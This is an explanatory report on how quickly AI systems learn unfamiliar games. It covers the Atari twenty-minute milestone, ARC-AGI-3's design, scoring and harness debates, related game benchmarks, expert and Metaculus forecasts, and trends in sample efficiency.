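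Feasibility is much less certain for an agent that starts from random weights. More computing could raise its scores considerably, but probably not on games with rare rewards, such as Private Eye. However, a system can fail at 28 of the 57 games and still meet the milestone, so a lab could ignore the hardest games and concentrate on those of medium difficulty.

### An experiment that would settle it

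Researchers could start by publishing the scores at 18,000 steps from their existing learning curves, which would replace the projections with measurements. Human performance would still be unknown, and the scores would underestimate what an agent tuned for twenty minutes of play could do.

The decisive experiment would compare agents with new players on all 57 games. Each agent's designers would tune it on other games and fix every setting, then train it for 18,000 steps on each of the 57, with ten runs per game. About 70 new players per game would practise for twenty minutes, and then agents and people would take the same test. An agent would meet the milestone if its average score beat the typical new player's on at least 29 games.

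Testing two systems would cover the main interpretations of the milestone. One would start from random weights, and the other would be a pretrained model given only the screen and the score, with no names for the game or its objects. The researchers would first test the pretrained model for prior knowledge of each game. They would also record each person's first episode, for anyone who prefers the lenient definition of a novice.

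The cost would be small for a large lab. If each player received the most that Tsividis and colleagues paid anyone, the human part would cost about $16,000. At DreamerV3's speed, 570 runs with twenty minutes of play each would take about 24 days on a single graphics card. An agent that searches or makes many more updates would take longer, but a lab could run the games in parallel.

A pass would show that the milestone is feasible, but a failure would show only that the tested agents couldn't meet it. If an agent won 25 games, that would suggest a leading lab could win the other four within a year. If both entrants won fewer than ten, it would be hard to keep calling the milestone feasible.

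## Testing fast learning on unfamiliar games

The survey's companion item is to play a randomly selected computer game at novice level after less than ten minutes, and the system may train on other games beforehand. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast from the 2023 round gave this item at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

The ten-minute item allows half as much play as the Atari milestone, but it lets a system use much more prior learning. An agent could meet the Atari milestone by starting from random weights on each game. That approach is unlikely to work in ten minutes on a game that could come from any genre. Developers also can't tune a system to a game they don't know in advance, so the system needs a general ability to learn games, acquired from broad experience, which is roughly what a human novice has.

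A pretrained model may already have read about a game picked at random from those on sale, just as it may have read about Atari games. Test designers can prevent this by making new games and keeping them secret.

### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

The best-known test of this kind follows a definition that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for a fixed level of skill:

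intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system can't simply carry over from what it already knows or has practised.

Sample efficiency as 1/S counts only experience in the game being learned. Suppose two agents each master a new maze game in 500 moves, but one has already practised on a thousand similar mazes. Their sample efficiency is the same, but by Chollet's definition the practised agent is less intelligent, because it had more experience and less left to work out. A model that has memorised a game's rules also gets little credit under this definition, because its prior knowledge is large and the game is hardly new to it.

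Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. Test designers can approximate them by building tasks that need only knowledge nearly everyone has, then counting how much experience a system uses. Chollet also wanted the tasks to be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise build their own understanding of the tasks into the system.

### How ARC-AGI-3 games are built and kept unseen

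In 2024 Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests based on this definition. The first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles with coloured grids. The third, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of 135 games.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

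A small studio of game designers made the games. The designers could rely on a few basic ideas: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues found that familiar pictures help people, and these rules remove much of that help.

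To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If one existed, the games were probably too similar. They also ran random play for up to a million steps, and it could not win any level after the first.

Only 25 of the games are public. *ARC-AGI-3* assigns 55 to a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models and another 55 to a prize competition. The private games use rules that mostly don't appear in the public ones, and each game has a four-character code instead of a name, so that its title contains no clues about the game. Testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers. ARC Prize therefore leaves web search off and requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some games may leak over time.

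The organisers took these precautions because of their experience with the static puzzles. They had given Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles in which numbers stood for colours, without specifying which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, so it had evidently been trained on many such puzzles.

### What the human players did

The organisers tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while a later release of the data lists 458. Each person came for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game completed. They had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped the attempt after 30. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes, so most players, much like the survey's novice, were new to the game and had played it for under ten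 minutes.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100% on it. This means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person can complete them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The 100% figure is therefore evidence that the games are fair, but a poor estimate of how well a novice plays them.

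### Scoring by actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures experience in actions. Each move a player submits to the game counts as one action, and thinking time doesn't count. For each level, the organisers set the human baseline at the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. Because this excludes people who got stuck, the baseline is somewhat harder to match than a typical newcomer's play.

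ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula:

level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. In a made-up game with five levels, an agent might do as follows.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
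| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 |

The game score is (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.03 / 15, or 27%. The agent's total score is the average over all games.

This agent scored 27% despite completing four of the five levels, and would have scored 41% without the squaring. The organisers square the ratio to separate agents that use almost as few actions as people from those that waste many. The score is therefore not the share of games an agent can solve, since an agent that completes every level of every game with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%.

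An agent can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, up to a cap, but this can't make up for levels it never completes. The organisers also stop a run once the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. Some levels take people fewer than five actions and others about 50, so the limit ranges from about 25 actions to 250. The Atari agent NASDAQ, which begins with 2,000 random steps, would reach the limit before it started learning.

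### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best models scored 0.5% or less. The table combines the launch scores from *ARC-AGI-3* with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and leaves out many weaker models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
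| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller and cheaper models still score lower. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, although both solve about 90% or more of the original static puzzles.

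ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three ways the spring models failed. They often noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule. Sometimes they completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training, so broad experience could also hinder them.

By September these problems had largely gone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the moves of GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, with those of the human players. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. The organisers found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually needs about as many actions as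 a person. They had expected AI to need many more, even when it solved a game.

However, the jump from 30% to almost 100% in six weeks exaggerates how much the models improved. The GPT-6 score matches the result of a run in which the organisers also changed the software around the model.

### Whether the software supplies the skill

A language model needs a program, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model each screen, passes its chosen action to the game and determines what the model can remember from one turn to the next. Someone who knows the games can write a harness that also gives the model instructions for exploring or searches for solutions itself. The score then measures the programmer's understanding as well as the model's.

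To show how much a purpose-built harness can raise scores, the organisers published one that replays human solutions and scores 100% on the public games. They also hired researchers to build more general harnesses for three of the public games, then tested these on the rest. On a version of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on BP35 it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The organisers concluded that success with a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones, and they kept purpose-built harnesses off the official leaderboard.

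Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on, so the harness helped on at least one game it wasn't built for. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts self-reported results, lists an agent by the same Duke team at 50.2% on the 25 public games. Those three games could have contributed at most 12 percentage points of that score. The agent lets a model use short Python programs to search a record of its own play, a fairly general kind of help.

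By the end of July, when the official record was 30%, three other developers had reported scores of 99% or more on the public games. One system has the model write a program that imitates the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan, much as the Atari agents with world models do. But the developers could study the public games while they worked, and the leaderboard doesn't give these systems' scores on the private ones.

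OpenAI objected that the official harness handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. Bigio and Sanders explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

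They turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%, so in July the model still scored below an ordinary newcomer.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost are reported. Different developers' models would then run under different conditions, which he considered acceptable.

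ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features. On the same 55 semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, depending on how much reasoning the testers requested.

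Chollet's distinction is reasonable. Human players remember their own reasoning automatically, and doing so helps with nearly any long task, not just a particular game. But even with the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is about twice the record from July, so better memory can't explain all of the progress.

Even with special harnesses banned, a company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the organisers can't inspect its training data. They try to limit the benefit by making the private games different from the public ones. Such training hardly matters for the survey's ten-minute item, because training on other games is allowed. It matters more under Chollet's definition, where it counts as experience and would lower the model's rating.

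### Popular games rebuilt for testing

ARC-AGI-3's games don't require quick reactions, and they leave out familiar objects and most of the visual features of commercial games. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) start from games that people already enjoy. They selected 100 from the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and had a language model write a simplified version of each. A person then played each version and asked the model for corrections until the game worked properly.

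Each of 106 people recruited online played ten of the games for two minutes apiece, so each game had about eleven players. Seven models played for the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model looked at recent screenshots, read its own notes and chose its actions for the next second. Unlike the players of ARC-AGI-3, the models received a description of the game.

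The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. Ying and colleagues calculated this as a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. They set the human median to 100 on each game and counted any result below 1 as 1, so scores of 100 on one game and 1 on another average 10, not about 50. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games. If a model scored 1 on 35 of 100 games, an overall figure of 8.5 would mean a geometric mean of about 27 on the other 65, still far below the human median.

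Three annotators rated how much each game demands of seven abilities. Scores were lowest on games that rely heavily on memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works. The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions were not the main problem. Attributing the low scores to any single ability is harder, because most games need several at once and scores fell sharply as the number rose. The memory result may also be partly due to the harness, which limited the models to notes and recent screenshots. A similar restriction held back GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

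The strongest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all older than the ones that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The 8.5% is therefore a baseline, not an estimate of what the models of late 2026 can do. The games are also more familiar than those in ARC-AGI-3, to both people and models. In a separate check, people rated the rules of the rebuilt games as very close to those of the originals, which are among the most popular games in the world.

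### Starting well without improving

A high score on a first attempt can come from good general knowledge, quick learning or both. Researchers can separate the two by letting a system play the same game repeatedly and checking whether it improves. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) did this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the test takes a person two to four hours to play.

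The models received the rulebook and played up to 30 times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely improved, partly because they tried few of the possible decks, although the choice of deck can double the best achievable score. These three also kept taking avoidable damage. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took about 2.1 points of it per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

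Epoch AI thinks the models probably did better on their first playthrough than many inexperienced people would. If so, they could do as well as novices without learning quickly. However, the study's human comparison relies only on one expert's recollections and a rough guess about beginners. The models also predate GPT-6, and much of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came after the study appeared in July.

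### What each test counts

These tests all limit experience, but they measure it in different units, and a system can look efficient in one and wasteful in another.

| Test | Limit on experience | What is free | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari milestone | 20 minutes of play, or 72,000 frames | Computing time | Novices, not defined further |
| Ten-minute item | Under 10 minutes of play | Training on other games | A novice |
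| ARC-AGI-3 | Five times the median person's actions on each level | Thinking time; cost appears beside the score | Median of the first-time players who completed the level |
| AI GameStore | 2 minutes of game time | Pauses for thinking | Median of about eleven players |
| Earthborne Rangers | 10 or 30 playthroughs | Thinking time | One expert |

An Atari agent makes 18,000 decisions in twenty minutes, most of them trivial, such as continuing to move left. A person can finish a level of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer than 50 actions, and may think hard before each one. Counting actions therefore favours a system that thinks for a long time before acting. The models in the AI GameStore study would look far worse if measured in real time, because many took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game.

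Measured by cost per game, people were still about 27 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game before bonuses. That gap may not last, because one purpose-built system scored 99% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 per game, according to its developer.

The ten-minute item limits only play, so cost and thinking time don't matter. The leading models now clearly meet it on short turn-based puzzle games. They complete games they have never seen, usually with fewer actions than the people who completed them, and a typical newcomer fails more often than not. But a randomly selected computer game could also be a racing game, a shooter or a long adventure, and there is much less evidence for those. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay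 the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends, but the game is a sequel and doesn't require quick reactions. The AI GameStore games cover more genres. Running the newest models on its 90 unpublished games for ten minutes each, and comparing them with people given the same time, would test the item much more closely.

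## What the milestone tells a forecaster

Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that their short-range milestones would eventually show how reliable researchers' predictions are. The twenty-minute milestone is now old enough to use for this purpose. It can also help test the common assumption that a machine that learns games quickly is closer to general capability.

### Ten years of survey forecasts

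The combined forecast for the milestone from the 2016 answers was 6.6 years, which points to the start of 2023. The median answers, which Levermore lists, were a 10% chance after two years (2018), 50% after five (2021) and 90% after ten (2026).

The dates differ mainly because of how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. Suppose three people give the milestone an 80%, a 50% and a 5% chance of happening within five years. The middle person's 50% date is five years away, but the average probability by then is only 45%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement calls.

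The combined forecast also mixes two versions of the question. Some people named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone being reached. Others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which works poorly for a milestone this close, because someone who expected it in three years could only give a high probability for year ten. Asking about fixed years also tends to produce later forecasts. In 2023, it gave an expected wait of 34 years for machines that outperform people at every task, compared with 17 years when people named the years themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Another is that the people surveyed may be unusually optimistic about their own field.

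The table shows the year in which each milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible. The combined forecasts are from Grace and colleagues, and the median answers are from Alexander.

| Milestone | Combined forecast, 2016 | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
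| Play a random computer game at novice level after under 10 minutes | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | 2024–25 | 2032 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 |

In 2016, the median respondent thought the twenty-minute milestone was five years away. Six years later, it was still five years away.

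Grace and colleagues give the 2023 survey's date for the Atari milestone only in a chart, which appears to list milestones in order of expected date. Atari comes just before fine-tuning a language model, which had at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028 according to the survey, so the Atari date is probably 2028 or earlier. The 2023 survey drew on authors from four more publication venues, but this hardly affected the result, because their Atari forecasts differed from the original group's by about seven weeks.

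Among people who named years for fixed probabilities, the expected wait was about 1.6 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022. The surveys were about 15 months apart, so the expected date had roughly stopped moving later. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 years longer to 3.6 years shorter, so the wait may not have shrunk.

### What a receding date means

A forecaster who sees that an event hasn't happened yet should usually move the expected date back. The size of the shift depends on the original forecast. The 2016 median answers fit a gamma curve, the type that Grace and colleagues used, in which the chance that the milestone is still unmet after t years is

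e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t / 1.87

Under the median view in 2016, the chance that the milestone would still be unmet was 38% after six years and half that, 19%, after about 8.2 years. Someone who held this view, and learned by 2022 only that the milestone was still unmet, should therefore have expected it in 2024, but the 2022 respondents said 2027.

Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. The 2022 respondents may have had good reasons for being less optimistic, but the published evidence supported more optimism. In 2021, EfficientZero had achieved a median score above the professional tester's after two hours of play.

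Alexander suggests that people without a detailed view choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. For a problem that seems hard but not impossible, they say five or six years, whatever the current year. In the six years between surveys, the predicted date for the twenty-minute milestone moved six years later. The median date across all 32 milestones moved three years, about halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away.

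Respondents in 2022 also gave future dates to things AI had already done. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had beaten leading professionals in 2019. Alexander considers whether they were confused because they assumed that everything on the list was still unsolved. But he notes that they did just as badly on five tasks they expected to take four to ten years, which ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey. A forecast of 2027 for the Atari milestone is therefore very weak evidence that it was out of reach in 2022.

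The 2016 forecasts did better as a group, and Levermore gave them a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The forecasts would have scored worse if every wait had been 1.5 times longer or shorter.

The experts' record now depends much more on how one reads the milestone than it did in 2023. Levermore counted the Atari forecast as 50%, so its squared error was 0.25 whether or not AI had met the milestone by February 2023. By mid-2026, the median forecast had reached 90%. Its squared error would be 0.01 if the milestone only has to be feasible, as it probably is, but 0.81 if it requires a public demonstration.

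Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. AI has continued to exceed expectations in coding. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the set soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and later versions may be harder. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact.

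### The milestone that allowed unlimited play

In 2016, researchers expected AI to beat novices after twenty minutes of play before it beat professional testers on every Atari game, but it beat the testers first. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the tester's scores on all 57 games of the usual set, about five years ahead of the combined forecast.

Agent57 learns a range of strategies, some for scoring points and others for exploring unfamiliar situations, and adjusts how much it uses each one. This helped in games where points are rare, but the agent needed nearly 80 billion frames per game, or about 42 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) introduced an agent called MEME that reduced this to 390 million frames. That is about 75 days of play, still more than 5,000 times the milestone's twenty minutes.

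The forecasts probably failed here because the respondents judged the tasks by how hard they would be for a person. Beating professionals on every game sounds harder than beating beginners on half of them. But unlike the twenty-minute milestone, the tester milestone doesn't limit how much a system can play, so a lab that can run thousands of emulators at once can make up for slow learning with more play.

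In 2022, the median respondent still expected the tester milestone to take until 2027, so most respondents probably had not heard of Agent57's result or did not think it counted. A few commentators dispute that Agent57 met the milestone.

The Go item in the table also tests sample efficiency. According to its wording, DeepMind's AlphaGo had played roughly 100 million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000, a ratio of 2,000. The ratio for the Atari milestone is about 2,800. Yet the combined forecast was 17.6 years for Go and 6.6 for Atari. The main difference is that the Go program must beat the best players in the world, while the Atari program must beat only novices.

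### The trend in sample efficiency

A forecaster could extrapolate measured progress instead of asking experts. Dorner did the measuring in 2021, using learning curves from published papers. For each agent, he read off how many frames it needed to match the median score of an older agent, such as DQN, across the usual 57 games. He recorded the lowest number published by each date and fitted an exponential curve:

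frames needed after t months = starting frames × 2^(−t/d)

Here d is the doubling time, the number of months sample efficiency takes to double. It was 11 months when the target was DQN's score, 10 for Double DQN's, 15 for the dueling network's and 18 for C51's. Dorner also studied simulated robots, where doubling times averaged 11 months for agents given exact positions and speeds, and 5 months for agents that learned from images.

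Dorner's paper converts DQN's 200 million frames into 38.6 hours of play per game, but at 60 frames a second they last 38.6 days. The rest of the calculation is unaffected, since multiplying 38.6 days by the 450-fold growth in frames gives 47.6 years, the figure Dorner reports for the largest projects.

Going from 200 million frames to the milestone's 72,000 takes 11.4 doublings of sample efficiency. If each doubling takes 11 months, counting from DQN's publication in February 2015, an agent would need only twenty minutes of play to match DQN's median score by August 2025. If each takes 18 months, that would happen in 2032. DQN's median score was close to the professional tester's level, so an agent would reach a novice's level sooner on the same trend.

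### How well the trend has held

BBF is a good test of Dorner's estimate because it appeared two years after Dorner's paper. Across 55 games, its performance after 400,000 frames roughly matched DQN's after 200 million. That is a 500-fold improvement, or nine doublings, in just over eight years, which gives a doubling time of 11 months, the same as Dorner's estimate. The match is partly luck, since the comparison is approximate and the set of games slightly different, but the trend clearly didn't stop in 2021.

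Progress seems to have slowed since. After two hours of play, BBF had an interquartile mean of 1.045 in 2023, and Chen and colleagues' agent reached only 1.07 in 2026. EfficientZero's median rose from 1.09 in 2021 to 1.29 in its second version in 2024. EADream's results give a rough idea of how much extra play would produce the same gain. Its median rose from 0.65 to about 1.2 with ten times as much play, or roughly 20% for each doubling. If EfficientZero improves with more play at a similar rate, its second version's gain was equivalent to about one doubling of play in over two years. Dorner's 11-month doubling trend would have produced two or three doublings in that time.

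Dorner warned that progress could slow if much of it came from tuning. Retuning Rainbow for short training made it more than ten times as sample-efficient on a smaller set of games. Such a gain is real, but a team can make it only once with a given agent. Early agents had been tuned for their final score, so some of the measured trend may reflect researchers starting to care about sample efficiency.

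Other selection effects are harder to remove. Dorner chose popular tasks, which probably attract steadier progress than neglected ones. A single unusually good or misread learning curve can hold the record for years. The record for the C51 target changed only once in three years. The sample count also leaves out the play used to develop each agent. When OpenAI's developers retrained their Dota 2 program with the final design, training took less than a third as long.

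The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the starting point. Going from Agent57's nearly 80 billion frames to MEME's 390 million in 30 months implies that sample efficiency doubled about every four months. But Agent57 was designed to win every game, not to save frames, so there was a lot of waste to remove.

No exponential trend of this kind can continue indefinitely. Dorner calculated that if the trend for one simulated walking task continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, or around 2027. The trend would end long before that, because an agent needs a minimum amount of information to discover what the task is.

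### An Atari game as a sign of general AI

Thousands of predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus depend partly on an Atari game. The question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admission test), and learn Montezuma's Revenge. The system must explore all 24 rooms of the game using only the screen and the normal controls, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

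The Metaculus question allows 300 times the milestone's twenty minutes, but it is harder in one respect because it requires success at Montezuma's Revenge. A system can fail at that game and still meet the milestone, since it only has to win half of the games. Codex's 400-point run was far from visiting every room.

The rules for settling the Metaculus question also differ from the survey's. According to Our World in Data (2023), a system qualifies through a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by its developers that it can meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The survey asks only whether a leading lab could do the task within a year. The Metaculus question could stay open for years because no developer has tested its best model on a 1980s game.

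The Metaculus community's median forecast has been moving later. In February 2025, with 1,591 forecasters, it was 2026. By September it was 16 April 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from January 2026 to May 2030, and in October it was 17 October 2027. The median had moved at least nine months later in about eight months, during rapid progress in AI. Some forecasters may have been reacting to the remaining conditions, and others to the lack of any attempt.

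A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a limit of 30 minutes, close to the milestone's. In December 2024 its median forecast was July 2025. By May 2025 the median was January 2026, and by November it was April 2026, nine months later than the December forecast. Only about 60 people had taken part, and few new ones joined, so the estimates may reflect old predictions expiring more than anyone's current view.

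The site's forecasters had an easier task with Anthony's question *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017). When it closed in August 2018, their estimate was June 2019. AI had met the tester's standard by March 2020 at the latest, when Agent57 appeared.

The title "weakly general AI" could mislead, because a system could meet every condition and still be unable to run a small business or repair a boiler. The conditions are a few separate tests, and Alexander calls them a lower bar than doing everything people can do.

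### Does slow learning show that something is missing?

The milestone matters partly because some believe that people learn quickly through an ability that machines lack. Lake and colleagues argued in 2016 that people build models of how things work, unlike a program that learns from points alone. More play would raise such a program's score without giving it that ability, and it would have to start again with each new task.

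Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about language models in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said these models generalise dramatically worse than people. Evolution might have prepared people to see and walk, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people also learn those from few examples, they probably have a better way of learning, not just better prior knowledge.

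Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had told Patel a month earlier that models lacked continual learning, the ability to retain what they pick up while working. He expected fixing this and other weaknesses to take about a decade.

The opposing view is that the slow learning only has to happen once. A model trained on a huge range of text, images and problems can then learn a new task from a few examples, because it has already learned most of what it needs. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in seventy years, and developers train leading models on trillions. By that count the models are extremely inefficient, but a user who gives one a new task doesn't have to repeat the pretraining. The clearest evidence that broad training can make later learning fast is ARC-AGI-3, where the best score rose from 0.5% at the launch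 in March 2026 to almost 100% in September.

Progress in mathematics is even stronger evidence against the view that data-hungry learning can't go far. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. It did so without first learning to use data as sparingly as people do.

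So the milestone can't be a necessary step on the way to highly capable AI. Sutskever could still be right, because mathematics is unusually favourable to slow learners. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can attempt millions of problems and have each attempt checked, much as an Atari agent can play millions of games in an emulator. The OpenAI result shows how far a system can get with abundant practice, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where practice is limited.

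Meeting the milestone wouldn't be sufficient either. An agent could meet it by learning very efficiently to track moving objects and time its joystick moves, and still be useless at anything else. How the agent passed would matter more to a forecaster than that it passed. If a pretrained model learned 57 disguised games from the screen alone, its skill would be likely to carry over to other tasks. Success by an agent designed for Atari and started from random weights would mainly be evidence that its designers understood reinforcement learning better.

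When most people expect a pass, a failure is more informative. By Bayes' rule, a pass that was likely anyway should change a forecast little. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs within five years. She thinks a well-funded attempt at the milestone would succeed with 95% probability if that will happen and 80% if it won't. A pass raises her forecast only to about 34%. A failure, which she thought four times as likely if it won't happen, lowers her forecast to about 10%.

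### Cheaper computing is a different trend

Dorner cites measurements that show why forecasters should not treat falling costs as evidence that machines need less experience, as they sometimes do. Between 2012 and 2018, the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, halved every 16 months. In a separate contest from October 2017 to September 2018, the cost of training to a fixed accuracy on the same collection of images fell by a factor of 184, or perhaps 88, depending on which early entry is the starting point. The networks became much cheaper to train, but they still learned from the same collection of more than a million labelled images.

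Sample efficiency can also improve while total computing rises. The retuned Rainbow needed less than a tenth of the play, but one version used 32 times as much computing for each step. If the play fell exactly tenfold, the total computing would have more than tripled. That is a poor trade for an Atari agent, which can get more emulated play at almost no expense, but it would be an excellent one for a robot that breaks something once an hour.

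Cheaper computing can improve sample efficiency by making it affordable to train on each example more often or to use a larger network. Dorner cites evidence that larger language models learn more from the same amount of text. A forecaster who expects computing to keep getting cheaper should therefore expect some improvement in sample efficiency too. But the price of running a model is not a direct measure of how many examples it needs.

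### Where experience stays scarce

Robotics is the clearest case of scarce experience. Training one robot on a single task with as much experience as Agent57 used would take 42 years, or about five months with a hundred robots if none broke down.

Dorner lists several ways to reduce the real-world practice a robot needs. Engineers can train it in simulation, varying the simulated friction, weight and lighting so that it copes with real conditions. They can also pretrain it on recordings of similar tasks, or have it copy a person first, so that it starts out behaving safely. If these techniques work well enough, a robot may need little real-world practice even though its learning method is no more efficient.

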